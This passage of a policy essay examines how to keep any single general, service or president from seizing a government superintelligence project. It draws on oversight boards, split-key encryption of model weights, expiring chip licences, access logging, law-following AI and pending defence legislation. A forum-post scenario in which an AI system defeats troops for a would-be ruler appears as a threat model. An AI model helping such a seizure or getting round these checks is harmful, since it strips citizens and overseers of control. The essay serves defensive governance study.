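A liaison seat would give the services test results, early warning and a right to take complaints to the president, much as the liaison committee of 1946 did. This concession would carry little risk as long as the officers did not also learn to run the system. Short postings would help, as would a rule that nobody on loan from a service could hold passwords or work unsupervised at the data centre.

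Somebody in Congress would have to oversee the project, and at present several committees could claim the job. The armed services committees know the generals best and might be too sympathetic to them. After 1946 a single joint committee covered atomic energy, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". But a specialist committee can grow too close to its subject. Critics came to see the atomic committee as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

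Members of Congress are discussing a committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both houses, but he lost the Senate Democrats' leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands.

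### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for oversight inside a government project, proposing seven features after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance.

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff also get an emergency channel and a way to dissent.
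- **Pauses.** Any technical worker can halt a training run for a short time, and longer halts need approval from more senior people.
- **A board.** Civilians lead a board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety measures work, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division.** It tracks foreign projects and plans for crises.
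- **A verification project.** It develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **A plan for automated research.** It limits how much of the work AI systems may take over.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these features mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, and leaves the concentration of power largely outside the paper's scope. Several of them would still hinder a service that tried to take control, the board most of all. An act of Congress would authorize the board to decide whether the project could train a larger model, use one internally, or give one access to new systems and data. If the Navy wanted the model connected to its command network, the project would need the board's permission.

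Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would combine the expertise of the U.S. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The board has up to five expert members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department has to answer its recommendations but can reject them. The commission, which licenses civilian reactors, makes binding rules. The plan would also require a supermajority for decisions that would be hard to reverse. If that meant four votes out of five, any two members could block a general's request.

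Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, so that the board does not become too powerful. A general could therefore argue that moving the data centre to an air force base was a security matter outside the board's remit. To close this gap, Congress would need to add changes of custody to the list of decisions that require a vote.

The reporting rules would help the overseers keep up. AI companies already test their models after set increases in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's rule called for tests after each twofold increase, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. If each test led to a report, a hundredfold increase would produce six reports under the twofold rule, three under the fourfold rule and two under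 the sixfold rule. If that increase took two months, a committee that met every quarter might not see any of them in time.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The proposed version would alert the president and the project's overseers at the same time, perhaps over a network run by the NSA. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and it would be carrying even alarms about the department. Sending a copy directly to Congress by another route would reduce the risk of relying on the NSA.

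Many more people can safely have the power to stop the system than the power to start it. An engineer who saw unexpected soldiers at the gate could halt a training run, and under the plan the president could order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur might abuse the engineers' power, so a halt of more than about an hour would need senior approval.

It matters whom the project's auditor works for. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's own inspector general could be investigating whether the department was taking it over. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a special inspector general with technical staff. Congress has created special inspectors general before, for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescues of 2008.

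Dissenting staff would need protection too. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with members from outside their chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous. The law that protects contractors' employees covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who noticed that air force officers had taken over the night shift could hardly prove such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A simpler addition would protect any report that somebody had moved, copied or gained access to the weights without permission.

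One of the crisis plans could instead bring the armed forces into the project. The geopolitics division, which might sit inside the Defense Department, would prepare for an attempt by people within the project to seize power, and the response might include military intervention. Soldiers may well be the only people able to retake a data centre, so the plan would need to specify in advance who could call them in and when they had to leave.

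### Nobody decides alone

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If a government does go ahead, they say it should centralise as little as possible, share oversight among several bodies, write down what the AI may be used for, and let nobody make the main decisions alone. To limit centralisation, it might, for instance, put three companies' computers on one guarded site but let each company train its own model.

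Under proposed rules for AI use in the armed services, no single person should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and the forces should buy their systems from several suppliers. Security inside a project should also protect against its most senior executives, including any general in charge.

Constitutions have long divided authority over violence. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that republics stay free through this division as well as by winning wars. In the United States, Congress declares war and pays for it, while the president commands the forces. Deudney thought that nuclear weapons had damaged this arrangement because a president might have only minutes to answer an attack, too little time for Congress to debate. He called the result nuclear despotism. A superintelligence could weaken the division of authority over many more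 decisions if its owners let it act faster than a second person could consent. A required delay may therefore protect a constitution better than another committee would.

All these arrangements may come too late. The forum post *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* imagines that the head of a DARPA superintelligence programme decides to seize power. The president sends troops, the system defeats them, and Congress passes a law that nobody can enforce. If the system were that strong and that obedient, the law would indeed be unenforceable. But the argument depends on one person being able to command the system alone, which governments can try to prevent beforehand through the design of the locks and of the AI itself.

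### Code locks for bombs

A permissive action link is a coded switch built into a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, the switch keeps the arming circuits from working, so the bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Early versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones are electronic, take longer codes and can disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The officers guarding the weapon do not know the code. Senior commanders send it only with an order to use the weapon.

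The device therefore separates possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, which usually go together. An air force can store, guard and maintain a bomb for thirty years without being able to set it off. This made the near-complete transfer of the American stockpile less dangerous than it sounds, at least for the weapons that had locks.

Feaver called the difficulty behind such locks the "always/never" problem, because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Governments have settled it differently, and British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from outside. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had resisted locks in the 1960s, partly because they implied that senior officers might disobey orders. Locks on an AI project would find it hard to avoid the same implication, which would probably offend the officers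 around the project too.

### A lock for a model

The obvious equivalent for AI is to encrypt the weights and split the key among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this. Suppose the key is 7. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and give each key holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Replacing the line with a curve raises the number of holders needed to three or more. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

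The number of people who must agree sets the balance between "always" and "never". Suppose each of five key holders has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an unlawful demand and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a real emergency.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of an unlawful release | Chance that the system is unavailable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
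| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three out of five looks like a good compromise, but the figures assume that the holders decide independently. If all five worked for the defence secretary, one order might be enough to obtain every key, so they should have different employers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the American constitution bars Congress from giving executive work to an official it can remove, so a key holder who answered to Congress might be unlawful. The company that built the model, the Energy Department and a separate civilian agency would be easier choices.

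Agencies could also divide physical custody, with one owning the chips, another holding the keys and a third guarding the site. A service that only guarded the site could not run the system for a week without civilian help.

A nuclear bomb needs its code only once, just before use, but a model has to run for months to be worth having, and locking the stored file doesn't stop a copy that is already running. A better equivalent for a model would be permission that expires, so that the chips would stop unless several parties renewed their approval, perhaps every day.

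Researchers have proposed hardware of this kind for other purposes. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a RAND study of chips that would need a licence to operate. RAND saw them mainly as a way to enforce export controls, and judged them possible but several years from use. The developers of a programmable version thought they could build a convincing prototype with about 18 months of concerted work. If such chips existed, a government could use them on its own project as well as on foreign ones.

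Permission that expires would revive a worry from Lemnitzer's generation, that locks might jam. An enemy who cut the links between the key holders and the data centre could switch off the country's best system in the middle of a war. Monthly renewal would make that less likely, but a rebel officer could then use the system for up to a month.

Logging is easier to start now than more dramatic measures. The project would record who accessed the weights, who changed the training and what each user asked the model to do, and would send copies to an organisation outside the chain of command. A log cannot stop a seizure, but it is much more useful against a slow, lawful takeover in which each step looks harmless and nobody considers the steps together.

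### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another approach is to build the restraint into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when users order them not to. They feared "AI henchmen", loyal to their users and without scruples about crime. The threat of later punishment may not be enough to restrain the user, especially one who is about to take over the government. They were especially concerned about AI that does the state's work, because soldiers and officials have often thwarted unlawful orders by refusing to carry them out.

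Training an AI to obey the law gives it a high v, which in the earlier calculation about officers who join a coup is the value a person puts on the law for its own sake. If a general captured the data centre, the system would refuse to help him keep it. But this training would not stop a service from gaining control lawfully, because the system would work for the Army if Congress gave the Army the project.

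The system would also have to decide what the law was. Suppose a president orders a service to occupy the project's site, a judge forbids it, and the government appeals. The system would be taking sides in a constitutional dispute whether it obeyed the judge or waited for the appeal. Developers could reduce the problem by settling some cases beforehand, such as by training the system to follow the most recent court order unless a higher court suspends it.

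The Pentagon might object less than one would expect to a law-following model. It demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, and a law-following model would in principle do anything lawful. But the model itself would judge what was lawful, and the appeal court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear Claude making that judgment.

Anyone who can retrain the model can also make it stop obeying the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems that do research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties into models or bypass security. They also want independent teams to audit the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Buying from several suppliers adds some protection, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one model. It adds less if the suppliers all trained their models on the same data or used the same AI to write their code.

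### What American law covers

Congress has begun to regulate military AI, mostly through the annual defence act and mostly with weapons and office software in mind. Section 1533 of the 2026 act looks like the most relevant provision. It requires a team under the Pentagon's AI chief to write a common framework for assessing models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

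The definition of a major system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes those that the department uses solely for research, development or testing and has not deployed. A superintelligence project with 300 researchers and no operational users would not qualify, for both reasons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may well have few users, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

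Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires security rules for companies that build or host AI for the department. Officials have to weigh the danger of weak security against the drawbacks of slowing the work down. In his January strategy, Hegseth already told them that moving too slowly is riskier than having AI whose goals are imperfect. Autonomous weapons normally need senior officials' approval both before development and before use. If the department waives that review, Section 1061 gives it 30 days to tell Congress why. The act also created the steering committee on advanced AI, which can only advise.

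The 2027 act is unfinished. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare the House bill only with the Senate committee's draft. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December negotiators had nearly finished a compromise and had agreed to attach restrictions on chip sales to China. Both chambers still had to vote on the compromise.

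| Subject | House version | Senate committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The department must update its policy within a year and identify the human commanders responsible | Detailed rules in law on human supervision, stopping a system, testing and record-keeping |
| AI failures | A programme to report and fix incidents and weaknesses | A store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
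| Nuclear weapons | No matching ban reported | A ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one |
| Speed | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | A department-wide system for using AI agents |

The table draws on Basumallik and colleagues and three news reports: the MeriTalk article on the House vote, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the House committee's draft, which contains the framework for rapid deployment.

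The Senate's rules are stricter on paper, but they depend on people to enforce them. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons behave as expected against a realistic enemy, yet the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress can put pressure on the department to comply. Field notes that the Senate draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet its objectives, which is a minor penalty but probably an effective one.

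One proposal could create another contender for control of the project. The Senate committee's version provides for a separate command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is already planning one. A memo published on 3 December sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by next October, with "acquisition and service-like authorities", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The article's title suggests that Congress may not support the command. A joint command that could buy its own systems would have a budget to defend and an obvious claim to the most capable AI.

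Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill on the most advanced AI, separate from the defence act. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This requirement comes closer to the critical point than anything in the defence bills, though the bill is about companies.

These provisions don't specify who may hold the weights of a government superintelligence. They don't require a vote before a service receives a copy, or more than one person's consent before someone opens the file. A president who started a project today could choose its custodian more or less freely, subject to the budget.

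### What the safeguards could cost

Officers would object that all this makes the country weaker, and research on coup-proofing partly supports them. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed how Saddam Hussein's precautions against a coup hurt Iraq in its war with Iran. He promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and kept units from communicating freely. Iraqi forces fought much better after he relaxed these rules for some of them late in the war.

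An AI project can avoid the worst of this, because its safeguards don't have to affect the army's training or promotions. They would slow the project, however. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times as fast, human overseers would need at least 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. The plan therefore limits the acceleration. A country that feared a rival was months behind might not accept a limit, and keys and boards will not resolve that disagreement.

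Shutting the services out could also provoke them. Erica De Bruin, who studies how rulers protect themselves from coups, found that having a separate armed force to counter the army makes coups more likely to fail, but that creating one raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard that regular officers resented, and they overthrew him in 1966.

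The same risk appears in the earlier model of a bid. With the original numbers, a service bids once it thinks the project has a one in three chance of success. If a new statute cuts the service's own chance of winning control from 50 to 30 per cent, the service never bids. But if the statute also takes away the fifth of the benefits that the service expected, it again bids at a one in three chance. So legislators should use the same law to close the routes to control and guarantee the services a share of the results.

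Safeguards against generals may leave nobody able to refuse a president. Boards and auditors are less independent of the White House than they appear. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and that June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose binding powers Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a model. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of other independent bodies while their lawsuits continued. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose. But they argue that no leader can remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would never think of seizing power without an easy opportunity.

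Splitting control of the system among several keyholders would be a partial safeguard. If a senior officer held one of five keys and three keyholders had to agree, the services could not run the system by themselves, but the officer's refusal would still be one vote against a president who wanted to misuse it. The officer would need a fixed term, because otherwise the president could appoint someone more compliant.

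Legislators can supervise only what they know about. American law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, who can do little with the information because they cannot discuss it with colleagues. In November, Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with it on handling those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The companies in a superintelligence project would be federal contractors. If a committee asked one of them whether the Army had taken over the data centre, the president's lawyers might see the question before an engineer could answer it.

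Congress could discourage secrecy by making funds for new training runs depend on reports to a small committee. The founding statute might also give the committee its own cleared technical staff, its own copy of the access logs and the right to visit the site without notice. If the reports stopped, the funds would stop after 30 days unless both houses voted to restore them. A president could still defy such a law, but the project's contractors and the officers guarding it would then know that they were working without lawful funds.
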